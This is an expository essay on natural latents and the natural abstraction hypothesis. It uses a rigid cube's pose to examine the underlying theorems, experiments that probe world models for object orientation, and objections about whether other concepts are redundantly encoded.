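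### Stochastic and deterministic latents

A third reading has random noise of its own, so neither of the other readings determines it. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent "stochastic". A deterministic natural latent, such as a rounded pose, must satisfy the stricter condition that H(Λ | Xⱼ) is small for each part. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists for two observed variables, a deterministic one exists that is almost as good. This matters here because the translation theorem uses the stricter condition, while the Gaussian results use the looser one.

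Their first proof, published in August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, was wrong. It converted a stochastic latent into a deterministic one through a series of changes, each supposed to increase the error by only a small factor. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* how they worked through it for about 20 hours before finding the flaw. With Lorell's help, they constructed cases in which one change increased the error without limit.

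They still believed the conjecture. When they numerically optimised both kinds of latent for pairs of two-valued variables, the total error of the deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the stochastic latent. For three-valued variables, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

Harwood and Gillen also considered the simplest deterministic latents, which correspond to the two extremes of rounding. A constant latent has no redundancy error, but leaves all of the mutual information unexplained. A copy of one variable mediates perfectly, but the other variable may not determine it. A commenter showed that these extremes can both be inadequate, using two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, while a constant or a copy has an error of k bits. A coordinate of the cube would behave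 like these strings if noise scrambled its last digits without ever changing the earlier ones. But a small error can also change the earlier digits, as when 0.4999 becomes 0.5001.

Lorell's computer-checked proof of August 2026 settled the conjecture. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error (the two redundancy errors plus the mediation error) of at most C times that of the best stochastic latent. Lorell originally proved this with C = 1,771. Contributors have since reduced C to 96 and shown that it can't be lower than about 1.95. One of them has extended the result to any number of observed variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

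The theorem has to concern the total error. A stochastic latent can copy one variable with a small probability and otherwise stay blank, which explains slightly more agreement but makes the latent slightly less redundant. A deterministic latent can't always exchange one for the other in such small amounts.

For one coordinate of the cube, the best stochastic latent is the third reading, with a total error of 0.62 bits. Multiplying by 96 gives a guarantee of about 60 bits. This is useless, because a constant latent, which contains no information about the position, has an error of only 47 bits. A direct calculation shows that averaging the two readings and rounding to about five times the noise gives a total error of 1.25 bits, about twice the stochastic minimum. We therefore don't need the general theorem for the pose, though it will be more useful for variables that can't be analysed this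 directly.

### A plank that may have been sawn through

Alice and Bob have so far made exactly the same predictions. Real observers' predictions always differ slightly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) shows that a small probability in the wrong place can make a large difference.

Its example is a channel that transmits a million bits. One observer is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. The first observer's natural latent is the whole message, while the second's is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

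Alice believes that a plank is whole, and Bob believes that someone has sawn it through and left the two pieces in unrelated places. Each allows a chance of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, that the other is right. We round poses to a hundredth of a millimetre and a hundred-thousandth of a radian, so each pose takes about 100 bits.

For Alice, the two ends of the plank almost certainly have the same pose, and this pose is a natural latent. For Bob, seeing one end reveals almost nothing about the other, so the empty latent is natural. The errors are about a ten-thousandth of a bit in each case. Alice's and Bob's predictions are about 20 bits apart, but Alice's latent contains 100 bits and Bob's contains none. If the pose took a million bits, the predictions would still be 20 bits apart, so the difference in predictions places no general bound on the difference in latent size.

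The translation theorem doesn't apply, because Alice and Bob disagree about what they will see. This may not be a defect. If a carpenter tells Alice that the plank is in two pieces, she should stop using one pose for both ends, even though the message is short. Several commenters on the essay similarly argued that a small amount of evidence can reasonably change which concepts someone uses. One of them doubted that people and AI systems, or two AI systems with slightly different training data, would disagree in the way the example requires.

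*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers three remedies. One is to use a different measure of distance between predictions, since two distributions can be 50 bits apart and still be very different. Another is to assume a single true distribution and require the latents to be natural for it. The most developed is to build each observer's latent by resampling each observed variable given the others. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the observers agree to within about 100 bits on what any value of the latent implies about the channel. A later addition to the essay proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

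For the plank, one latent works for both observers. It equals the shared pose if the two ends fit together as one plank, and "two pieces" if they don't. Alice expects a pose and Bob expects "two pieces", but given the latent's value, both consider the ends almost independent, and for both of them each end determines the latent to within about a ten-thousandth of a bit. If they measure both ends and find that the ends line up to within a hundredth of a millimetre, Bob will change his mind, because two separate pieces would line up that closely with a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, far below the 2⁻²⁰ he gave to the plank being whole.

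## Testing whether learning systems find the pose unaided

The translation theorem applies to any model that explains how separate parts of an object agree. Experiments are needed to show whether learning systems arrive at such models. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they will represent an object's pose without being told to. Testing this prediction requires a system whose designers neither built the pose in nor trained the system on examples labelled with the correct pose.

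### A simulator that can only move objects rigidly

*RigidFormer* (Dou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that predicts how simulated objects move as they fall and collide. The network receives each object as a cloud of points, picks four well-spread points on it, called anchors, and predicts how each anchor will accelerate. The four predictions rarely fit a rigid motion exactly, so the program uses the Kabsch method to find the rotation and translation that fit them best. It then applies that motion to every point of the object.

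MOVi-B, one of the test sets, has eleven kinds of object, including gears, teapots and knotted rings. After 100 frames, or 0.4 seconds, RigidFormer's typical errors were 0.108 metres in position and 12.7° in orientation, compared with 0.176 metres and 17.9° for HopNet, the best earlier system. RigidFormer also ran over 350 times faster, partly because it computes interactions between whole objects instead of between thousands of surface points.

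Dou and colleagues varied the number of anchors in an earlier version of the system, which had somewhat larger errors. With three anchors, the fewest that can fix a pose, the errors after 100 frames were 0.198 metres and 19.0°. Four anchors reduced these to 0.161 metres and 15.3°, while eight gave a larger position error than four and almost the same orientation error. Resampling the four anchors at random made little difference (0.163 metres and 16.2°). A few points therefore summarize an object well for predicting collisions, and which points are chosen has little effect.

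None of this is evidence of convergence, because RigidFormer can represent only rigid motions. With random weights, it would still move every object rigidly, though to the wrong places. The designers also specify which points belong to which object. To simulate soft bodies, Dou and colleagues replaced the alignment step with a different module, so they chose pose as the summary before any training.

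A version without the rigid constraint would be more informative, because one could check whether training made its predictions nearly rigid. The published comparison apparently keeps the alignment in both cases and changes only whether the training signal passes through it. Passing the signal through the alignment reduced the position error from 0.169 to 0.161 metres.

### Reading a labelled pose from a partly hidden object

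Robots need to know the poses of objects that other objects partly hide. Researchers compare methods for estimating these poses on BOP, a collection of image sets with known poses. A method typically receives a 3D model of the object, which serves as the reference shape, and has learned from many labelled examples. The usual score is average recall, the share of objects whose estimated pose falls within a tolerance, averaged over several tolerances and three ways of measuring the error. According to *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025), an object counts only if at least 10 per cent of its projected surface is visible.

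Most objects in these images are almost fully visible, so the usual score is a poor test of whether a method can find the pose from only part of an object. In *WALDO*, Pakdamansavoji, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted the objects into ten bands by visible fraction, calculated the recall in each band and averaged the ten recalls with equal weight. The table gives both scores for FRTPose, the most accurate method they compared.

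| Image set | Usual recall | Recall with equal weight for each band |
|---|---|---|
| TUD-L | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| YCB-V | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| LM-O | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| T-LESS | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| IC-BIN | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| All five | 0.82 | 0.70 |

On YCB-V, if recall in the most visible band is about 0.9, the other nine bands average roughly 0.58. The method therefore finds the pose of a partly hidden object more than half the time, but much less reliably than that of a fully visible one.

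Part of the loss comes from errors in detecting the object. When Pakdamansavoji and colleagues gave their method, WALDO, the correct detections, its equally weighted recall rose from 0.56 to 0.70, removing about a third of its shortfall from a perfect score. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because an obstacle can hide the features that distinguish one orientation from another, such as the scratch on one corner of the copper cube.

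Even an unobstructed photograph shows only the near side of an object, so every method that succeeds on BOP recovers the pose from part of the surface. These results support the redundancy claim for everyday objects, at least for observers who have the reference shape. They can't show that a learner would find the pose unaided, because the labels already specified which six numbers to produce.

### Learning from video without labels

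*Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022) was an early attempt to find state variables without labels. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frames of a video through a narrow internal layer, then estimated how many independent numbers that layer needed. For a double pendulum, which has four state variables (two angles and two rates of turning), they estimated about 4.7. When they limited the network to four variables, two loosely matched the angles of the arms, and they did not recognize the other two. A learner can evidently find about the right number of state variables without finding the standard ones.

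In recent work, researchers more often look for a particular variable in a network that has already been trained. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the network's internal numbers. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of these numbers, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) gives one of the clearest tests for pose. Its system, LeWM, turns each video frame into an embedding of 192 numbers and learns to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action taken. A second part of the training objective spreads the embeddings out, because otherwise LeWM could predict perfectly by giving every frame the same embedding. LeWM receives no poses or rewards, although the actions may well help it pick out what moves.

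In one task, Push-T, the system learned from 20,000 recordings of an agent pushing a T-shaped block around a flat surface. In another, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down elsewhere. Maes and colleagues also tested PLDM, a similar system with a more complicated training objective, and DINO-WM, which uses an image encoder already trained on about 124 million unlabelled images. A linear probe could easily read position from all three systems in both tasks, with a correlation above 0.93 between its output and the true value. The correlations for orientation were very different.

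| System | T-block angle, linear probe | T-block angle, nonlinear probe | Cube yaw, linear probe | Cube yaw, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.062 | 0.164 |
| PLDM | 0.745 | 0.972 | 0.061 | 0.106 |
| DINO-WM | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.176 | 0.304 |

Yaw is the cube's angle about the vertical axis. Maes and colleagues conclude that fine rotational detail is hard to fit into a compact embedding. If the cube's faces look alike, its symmetry may be a simpler explanation. A fairer test would treat yaws a quarter turn apart as the same, for example by multiplying the angle by four before taking its sine and cosine. The T-shaped block has no such symmetry.

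The result for the T-shaped block holds under some changes. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) retrained LeWM, and a linear probe explained 90 per cent of the variance in the cosine of the block's angle and 87 per cent in its sine. Their figures for DINO-WM were lower, at 84 and 59 per cent, so the ranking of the systems depends on the details of the probe. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports correlations of 0.902 and 0.989 for LeWM, so close to the original values that they may describe the same trained network.

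Changing the sensor is a better test of whether different observers find the same variable. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) describes a version of LeWM that learns from 3D point clouds instead of pixels. The correlation between the block's predicted and true angle was 0.891 with a linear probe and 0.992 with a nonlinear one, almost the same as for video.

If we treat the probe's errors as Gaussian, a correlation of 0.99 corresponds to about 2.8 bits of information about the angle, roughly enough to tell which 45° sector it lies in. A chunk of the copper cube gives the cube's orientation far more precisely.

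Maes and colleagues compare trained systems only with one another, without an untrained encoder as a control. A network with random weights also preserves much of the picture, and a nonlinear probe might learn to extract the angle from that. Maes and colleagues also trained a decoder that could redraw the scene from LeWM's embedding, so the pose may be readable simply because the embedding preserves most of the picture.

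Another of their tests gives better evidence that LeWM gives more weight to position than to appearance. When they moved objects to random places partway through a video, LeWM's prediction error jumped. Changing an object's colour instead produced a smaller increase that was not statistically significant. However, the test doesn't single out orientation.

Results for large general-purpose vision models are less uniform. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests whether their internal features are enough to compare rotated objects, including the angular block figures that psychologists use. In the easier cases, the early and middle layers kept the necessary information, but most models lost it towards the final layers. For freely rotated figures, only the deepest layers of one large model, DINOv3 Huge, kept it. Whether a network represents orientation can therefore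 depend on which layer is tested.

### A readable pose may have little effect

A probe can amplify a signal that has almost no effect on the rest of the system. Suppose one number in an embedding equals the block's angle divided by 100. A linear probe multiplies it by 100 and recovers the angle perfectly. But if the system compares scenes by the squared distance between their embeddings, dividing the angle by 100 makes its contribution to that distance 10,000 times smaller.

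LeWM compares scenes in this way when it plans. It predicts the embedding that each of many action sequences would lead to, then chooses the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal picture. Hu and colleagues tested whether these distances increase with differences in the state of the scene, which in Push-T consists of the agent's position and the block's position and angle. For LeWM the rank correlation was only 0.13.

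LeWM's training objective may be partly responsible for the low correlation, because it favours equal variation in all 192 directions. If the six numbers describing the Push-T state occupied six of those directions, they would contribute only 3 per cent of the squared distance on average. For Gaussian variables, the correlation would then be √(6/192), or about 0.18. That is close to the measured value, but the estimate fits some of the other tasks badly.

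Hu and colleagues then trained two modified versions, both with the true state as a label. They trained one to make its distances match differences in state, and the other only to make the state easy to read. In the table, readability is the average share of variance that a linear probe explains, and planning success is an average over five search budgets with one of the study's two search methods.

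| System on Push-T | Readability | Distance correlation | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.92 | 0.13 | 64% |
| LeWM trained to make the state readable | 0.98 | 0.18 | 69% |
| LeWM trained to match distances | 0.95 | 0.77 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | 0.87 | 0.70 | 52% |

On Push-T, matching the distances helped planning no more than making the state readable did, although it helped more on the other four tasks. Push-T is the only one of the five whose labels included the orientation of a separate object, so the case for distance matching is weakest where it concerns pose. DINO-WM had well-matched distances and still planned worst, probably because it predicted future embeddings much less accurately. So neither measure is a reliable guide to how well a system uses the pose. LeWM must use it to some extent, because success in Push-T depends on the block's final position and orientation.

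### Changing the pose inside the network

A stronger test would be to change the network's internal record of the pose and check whether its predictions change to match. For example, an experimenter could take LeWM's embedding of a block at 30°, alter it so that the probe reads 60°, and have the system predict the effect of a push. That prediction should match the one the system makes from a real picture of the block at 60°, and a random alteration of the same size should not produce the match. If only the probe's reading changes, the system isn't using what the probe found.

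Researchers have begun to make such changes for motion. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks trained to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled video. They showed the networks simulated videos of a rolling ball. Probes could read the ball's direction of motion starting about a third of the way through the networks, and from there on many patches carried it redundantly.

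Joseph and colleagues found that direction was spread over 40 to 50 independent features at that depth. Altering one of them barely changed the direction the probe read, leaving it more than 80° from the target. Altering all of them together brought it to within half a degree. Because a probe measured the outcome, the experiment doesn't establish that the network's own predictions would also have changed. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) takes a similar approach, altering the internal features of VideoMAE while it runs.

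Joseph and colleagues also suppressed the short-range connections between patches at this depth. The share of variance in direction that a probe explained fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. Encoding direction and detecting impossible videos therefore depend on some of the same processing, but they don't seem to share a variable, because the features used for each overlapped no more than random ones would.

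They take this as evidence against compact physical variables that a network reuses across tasks. It is a problem for the idea that learners store the world in the same form as a physics textbook, but less of a problem for the translation theorem, which does not specify the form in which a model contains the pose.

To test redundancy, experimenters could train two networks on videos of the same moving block, showing each network a different half of the block. They would use some of the videos to learn to convert the first network's record of the pose into the second's. In new scenes, they would then transfer the pose from the first network to the second and check whether the second correctly predicted the motion of its own half. The transfer should fail with a loose rope, because a rope's two halves don't share a pose.

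## Deciding what the example shows about other objects

Wentworth and Lorell discuss solid objects to support a much broader claim, that very different minds will also share concepts such as "dog", "tree" and "law". How plausible the example of pose makes that claim depends on which features of a solid the argument relies on, and on whether other things have those features too.

### Why the argument starts with solids

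A few numbers can summarize a solid object. In AXRP's episode 15, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth points out that about six parameters give the position of a water bottle, although it contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10²³). When the interviewer adds that someone might also want to know whether the lid is open, Wentworth replies that this adds a few more parameters, for a total in the single or low double digits.

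People who see different sides of a solid can also agree about it, which matters for language. In the same interview, Wentworth asks how babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^(8 million) possible images. A baby who considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need a label for every image to learn the word, so babies must already have a fairly short list of things that a word might refer to. If that list comes from structure in the world, people can learn words from one another even if they have seen different apples.

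The speed at which babies learn words needs explaining, but the world's structure is only one possible explanation. Evolution may have given all babies the same expectations, which would let them learn one another's words quickly even if those expectations were arbitrary. Agreement between learners with different origins, such as people and neural networks, is better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

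The redundancy test also suggests which matter belongs to an object. If the copper cube sits on a saucer all morning, one pose describes both, and someone who sees only the saucer can predict where the cube is. Once somebody picks up the cube, the saucer's pose no longer predicts the cube's, but the positions of the cube's parts still predict one another. Applied to a day of ordinary use, the test therefore separates the cube from the saucer. If they were glued together, they would pass the test as one object, which seems right.

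Wentworth has suggested that many things are objects partly because their parts share something, though not always a pose. The parts of a pencil share a rotational velocity, those of a squirrel share a genome, and those of a cup of water share a chemical composition. These criteria can give different boundaries for the same thing. A dog's collar and gut bacteria move with the dog but don't contain its genome. One reader objected that a squirrel's genome hardly matters to anyone who isn't doing biology on the squirrel. If squirrels turned out to be two species living joined together, people would still treat each squirrel as a single animal. For a bare copper cube, shared motion and shared composition give the same boundary.

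Sharing a latent isn't enough to make regions an object, either. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth discusses an antenna that beams a television programme out of a house. Every region of air along the beam carries the programme, so the regions share a latent, but few people would call the beam an object.

### What changes when a gas freezes

For a gas in a piston that can exchange heat and molecules with its surroundings, Wentworth and Lorell take temperature and pressure as the natural latent. These determine the number of molecules per unit volume through the ideal gas law. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* explains why so few variables are useful, using an isolated gas whose molecules collide like billiard balls. Each collision amplifies small errors, so a prediction soon depends on the starting positions to more digits than anyone can measure. An error in the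 energy doesn't grow, because energy is conserved. Even a superintelligence with instruments of finite precision could eventually predict only the energy and a random distribution consistent with it.

Once a gas has frozen, you can also infer the pose of the whole solid from any large chunk. The laws that govern the atoms favour no particular position or orientation, so the solid settles into one of many equally good poses, which all its parts then share. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

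Wentworth and Lorell give a simpler example, the Ising model of a magnet. Each point on a large grid has a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. If this tendency is weak, distant regions are nearly independent, and the natural latent contains no information. If the tendency is strong, most magnets point the same way. Their common direction is then a natural latent of one bit, which can be determined from any large enough region.

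They regard this kind of change as the defining feature of a phase change. When a gas warms up, the value of a latent changes, but an observer can still find it with the same calculation on a chunk. When the gas freezes, the observer needs a different calculation. As we saw with the cube, freezing adds the pose and the geometry to the list of latents, and the temperature stays on it.

The definition depends on how long the observer watches. Pitch shatters under a hammer, but it drips through a funnel at about one drop a decade. An observer can use a fixed reference shape when comparing its parts over a minute, but not over a century. For copper at room temperature, a fixed shape would work over both periods.

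Which latents exist also depends on how people have arranged the material. If two pistons of equal width push against each other, the gases inside have the same pressure, so pressure is a natural latent across both, but their temperatures may differ.

### A dog, a nanomachine and the exclusive-or

A reader asked Wentworth and Lorell how their theory would apply to a dog. A single atom, even one with a label, could equally well belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Larger pieces give more information, and a piece containing DNA identifies the species. But the reader also imagined a nanomachine in which every atom has a planned place. The position of one arm might be consistent with both collecting material and travelling fast, and perhaps no small piece would reveal which the machine is doing.

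Scissors have the same problem in a simpler form. If they can lie in any direction on a table, the direction of one blade gives no information about how wide they are open, but the directions of both blades together give the angle between them exactly. Information theorists call such information synergistic, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* describes it as effectively the opposite of redundant information.

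The standard example is the exclusive-or of two bits, written A ⊕ B, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose A and B are independent tosses of a fair coin. Either toss alone leaves the exclusive-or completely uncertain, so the redundancy error is one bit. Someone who knows the exclusive-or can work out one toss from the other, so the mediation error is also one bit. The exclusive-or is therefore a worse latent than none at all, since both errors would be zero without a latent.

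A conserved quantity isn't always a natural latent. In the discussion under *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, a commenter imagines a world of bits in which the laws of physics can flip only an even number at a time. Whether the number of 1s is odd or even is then conserved, like the energy of an isolated gas, but nobody can find it without seeing every bit.

Wentworth agreed with the reader that neither version of redundancy suits a dog. One version requires every atom to reveal the dog, which is too strict. The other requires only that one atom be dispensable, which is too weak because we could ignore far more than one and still recognize the animal. He suggested requiring instead that most random subsets containing 2 per cent of the atoms be enough to recognize the dog. He hoped this would imply that the atoms' states are related in some simple way once we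 know it is a dog, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

He also explained why the simplest version fails. Exclusive-ors can hide information so that any 2 per cent of the parts reveal it and any fewer reveal nothing. A small case has three parts, any two of which are enough. Let S be the hidden bit, 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let a, b and c be separate coin tosses.

| Part | First bit | Second bit |
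|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a ⊕ S | c |
| 3 | b ⊕ S | c ⊕ S |

Each part alone is just two random bits. Parts 1 and 2 together contain a and a ⊕ S, which reveal S because they differ only if S is 1, and the other pairs reveal it in the same way. If the parts were independent, the table would contain six bits of information. It contains four, because S, a, b and c determine everything, so the parts share two bits. Once we know S, only three bits remain uncertain, so the parts share three bits instead of two. S therefore explains none of what the parts have in common.

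Wentworth thought a reasonable limit on the size of the parts might rescue the claim, because such constructions need enormous parts. Extending the table to 1,000 parts, any 20 of which reveal S, would require each part to have a bit for every group of 20 it belongs to, or about 7 × 10³⁹ bits. A thousandth of a 20-kilogram dog has an entropy of only about 10²⁵ bits.

That seems too optimistic, because far more compact codes exist. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, S is the first coefficient of a polynomial, and the other coefficients are random. Each part is the value of the polynomial at a different point. With 20 coefficients, any 20 parts determine the polynomial and therefore S, while 19 parts give no information about S. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by the prime 1,009, each of the 1,000 parts needs only about ten bits, so no realistic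 limit on the size of a piece of dog would exclude this code.

Looking at how information builds up may be a better way to exclude such codes. In Shamir's method, the first 19 parts give no information about the hidden bit until the twentieth is added, which reveals it completely. With a dog, 1 per cent of the atoms probably gives almost as much information as 2 per cent. Requiring the information to grow gradually would rule out the hidden bit, but it isn't clear that this would also imply the simple relation between atoms that Wentworth wanted.

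Functions that need nearly all of their inputs are common, at least mathematically. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* considers a randomly chosen function that turns a million bits into one. For almost any such function, someone who knows all but 50 of the inputs has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. A solid's position is an average to which each atom contributes very little, which makes it about as far from a typical function as possible. We therefore can't infer from its redundancy that other useful concepts are also redundantly encoded.

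### Where a thing is and what kind of thing it is

The dog objection is about what kind of thing the atoms form, rather than its pose. The same problem arises for the cube, because observers can't tell from a chunk deep inside it whether the whole block is a cube or a sphere. They know this only from the reference shape, which they learned by seeing the object at other times.

Using several moments also works to some extent for a dog. The reader who raised the objection suggested replacing the single moment with a three-dimensional film. Every frame shows the whole animal, so any one frame is enough to identify it as a dog. The reader found this approach unambitious, because many concepts seem to be about how parts work together at one moment. Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless use the same approach for the chair's geometry.

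They also suggest using a dog's properties as the parts, instead of its atoms. We can usually recognize a dog from its face, its fur, its bark or its genome alone, so redundancy holds fairly well. Mediation is harder to satisfy. Even if we know an animal is a dog, seeing a dachshund's short legs tells us a lot about the shape of its head, so the latent has to include the breed, and probably more.

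Finding the general properties of dogs requires yet another choice of parts. A single dog isn't enough, because it might have three legs, so Wentworth and Lorell use large random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts. If 1 per cent of all dogs had three legs, the share in a group of 1,000 would typically be within 0.3 percentage points of that figure. This case is closer to the biased die than to the pose of a chair.

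These latents can also be very large. The pose of the cube took about 166 bits at Alice's precision. A dog's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, or 600 megabytes at two bits a letter, and is only one of the things dogs have in common. The usual argument from limited memory is that a mind keeps the smallest summary that is still useful, but Wentworth and Lorell admit that this argument doesn't work here. People talked about dogs for thousands of years without knowing the genome. Wentworth and Lorell write that it is an open question why people organize their thoughts around a latent whose value they mostly don't know.

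The cube example extends more easily to the question of where a dog is. Each bone is nearly rigid, so an observer can find the bone's pose from a piece of it. The pose of the skull also determines the position of the jaw's hinge, but not the direction of the tail. In this respect a dog is like a pair of scissors with more parts and joints, and it is much easier to describe than a rope or a tablecloth.

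*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes a way to cover both questions. It adds a new variable for the information that each group of parts provides only when taken together, then separates out what the old and new variables have in common, layer by layer. One of these new variables would be the kind of object. The scheme is attractive but needs a lot of computation, since 300 parts form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. It also counts some information twice, as the essay acknowledges. For example, two coin tosses contain two bits of information, but listing them along with their exclusive-or takes three.

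### How much depends on the observer

Critics have also objected that redundancy depends on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both at +1 or both at −1. Either position determines the other, so the two share one bit. But a physicist might describe the same pair by its centre and its separation. The centre is +1 or −1 and the separation is always zero, so these two variables share no information. We could describe the copper cube the same way, with its pose as one variable and the atoms' displacements from the fitted shape as the rest. The pose would then be in only one variable and no longer redundant.

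This objection affects the rigid-body case. Wentworth replies that physics provides a preferred division, because matter interacts with what is nearby and observers receive their information from particular regions of space. The critics were not fully convinced, since physicists routinely use centres of mass. The reply seems good enough for a solid, because nobody can measure its centre of mass without observing some of its matter. It is less convincing for things that don't divide neatly into regions. For a legal system, Wentworth and Lorell use people, police and courts as the parts, which all share the same laws. They leave out mediation there because it would usually require many lower-level facts as background.

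Another difficulty is that latents can be mixed. An observer who can find a gear's speed and temperature from any patch can also find their product. Similarly, each large chunk of the cube gives the sum of the cube's height in millimetres and its temperature in kelvin. Recording this sum and the temperature gives the same information as recording the height and the temperature. The theory treats the two pairs as the same latent, so it doesn't predict that a mind will represent height and temperature separately. The natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that minds choose from a roughly discrete set of concepts, but the theorems don't establish this, even for solids.

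Natural abstractions might also depend on what an observer wants. In a conversation with Wentworth, one critic imagined someone who cares only about the position of a single particle in a gas. Knowing the pressure doesn't help this person locate it. Wentworth answered that, because of chaos, nothing else they could realistically measure would help either, so pressure, temperature and volume remain the best summary, even if they are useless for that purpose. The two agreed that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can sense.

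For the copper cube, the dependence on goals nearly disappears. Someone who cares about only one atom still wants the pose, because the pose and the reference shape locate that atom very closely. The dependence on senses remains, since someone with only a thermometer cannot find the pose, and someone who sees only the middle of a smooth face can find just three of its six numbers.

Wentworth expects such differences to shrink as observers become more capable, because they can build new instruments, such as thermal cameras. He also expects many of them to learn concepts they don't need yet. He compares their situation to a game in which the players find out late how to win, so they benefit from understanding the board in general. These predictions are plausible, but they don't follow from the translation theorem.

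A more sweeping criticism is that physics doesn't provide one natural description. To calculate the entropy of a gas, for example, physicists divide the possible positions and velocities into cells whose size they have to choose. To explain why entropy increases, they usually add an assumption about the early universe. Theories for different scales often don't merge smoothly. On this view, AI systems develop similar concepts mainly because people trained them on photographs and text from the same human-sized world.

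Little of this applies to the pose. We can fit six numbers to a set of atomic positions without choosing any cells or assuming anything about the early universe, though the orientation of a bent cube depends slightly on a convention. The criticism is stronger against temperature, which the cube needs as background, and against the experiments on neural networks, because people chose to film blocks at a scale where they look rigid. It is strongest against the idea that most important concepts resemble the pose. The critic accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes this generalization, and one example that fits the mathematics well can't settle the dispute.

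### Finding human concepts in an AI's model

Wentworth is interested in abstraction partly because it could help describe what people want. He says in the AXRP interview that he cares about things like trousers, windows and trees, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. A good theory of abstraction would therefore rule out nearly all goals that could be defined in terms of quantum fields, leaving far fewer candidates for human values. He also expects that if many kinds of mind converge on the same abstractions, researchers with the right mathematics will be able to find them inside neural networks.

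A rigid body is a useful test case because someone looking for a block's pose in a network knows in advance how many numbers to expect and how they should change when the block turns, whereas nobody has a comparable specification for "dog".

Even with a specification, the concept could be hard to find. Critics of the research point out that measures of information ignore how much computation it takes to use that information. An encrypted message can contain everything in the original and still be useless to anyone without the key. Similarly, Wentworth says in the interview that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting all of its inputs, working with what looks like noise and decrypting the result. But he expects training to favour solutions that still work after small changes to the data or the system, and he thinks these are more likely to use natural abstractions. The networks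 in which a simple probe could read the angle of a T-shaped block fit that expectation, but the angle is a very easy concept.

An AI might also come to care about something strange, such as a particular pattern of molecules, and adjust its concepts to fit it. Wentworth thinks people could still learn the pattern once they paid attention to it. He also thinks a capable AI would probably keep track of the general properties of human beings, because these are useful for many purposes. Neither claim is about solids, and the pose example provides little evidence for either.

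Some instructions to an AI can be specified with little more than poses. Keeping a vase upright involves two of the six numbers in its pose, and keeping it whole means, roughly, that its parts still share one pose. But keeping a dog healthy depends on how its organs work together, which can't be inferred from its position and orientation. Wentworth says that even for a water bottle, finding the concept may take a lot of data and prior knowledge about our particular world, in addition to a theory of abstraction.
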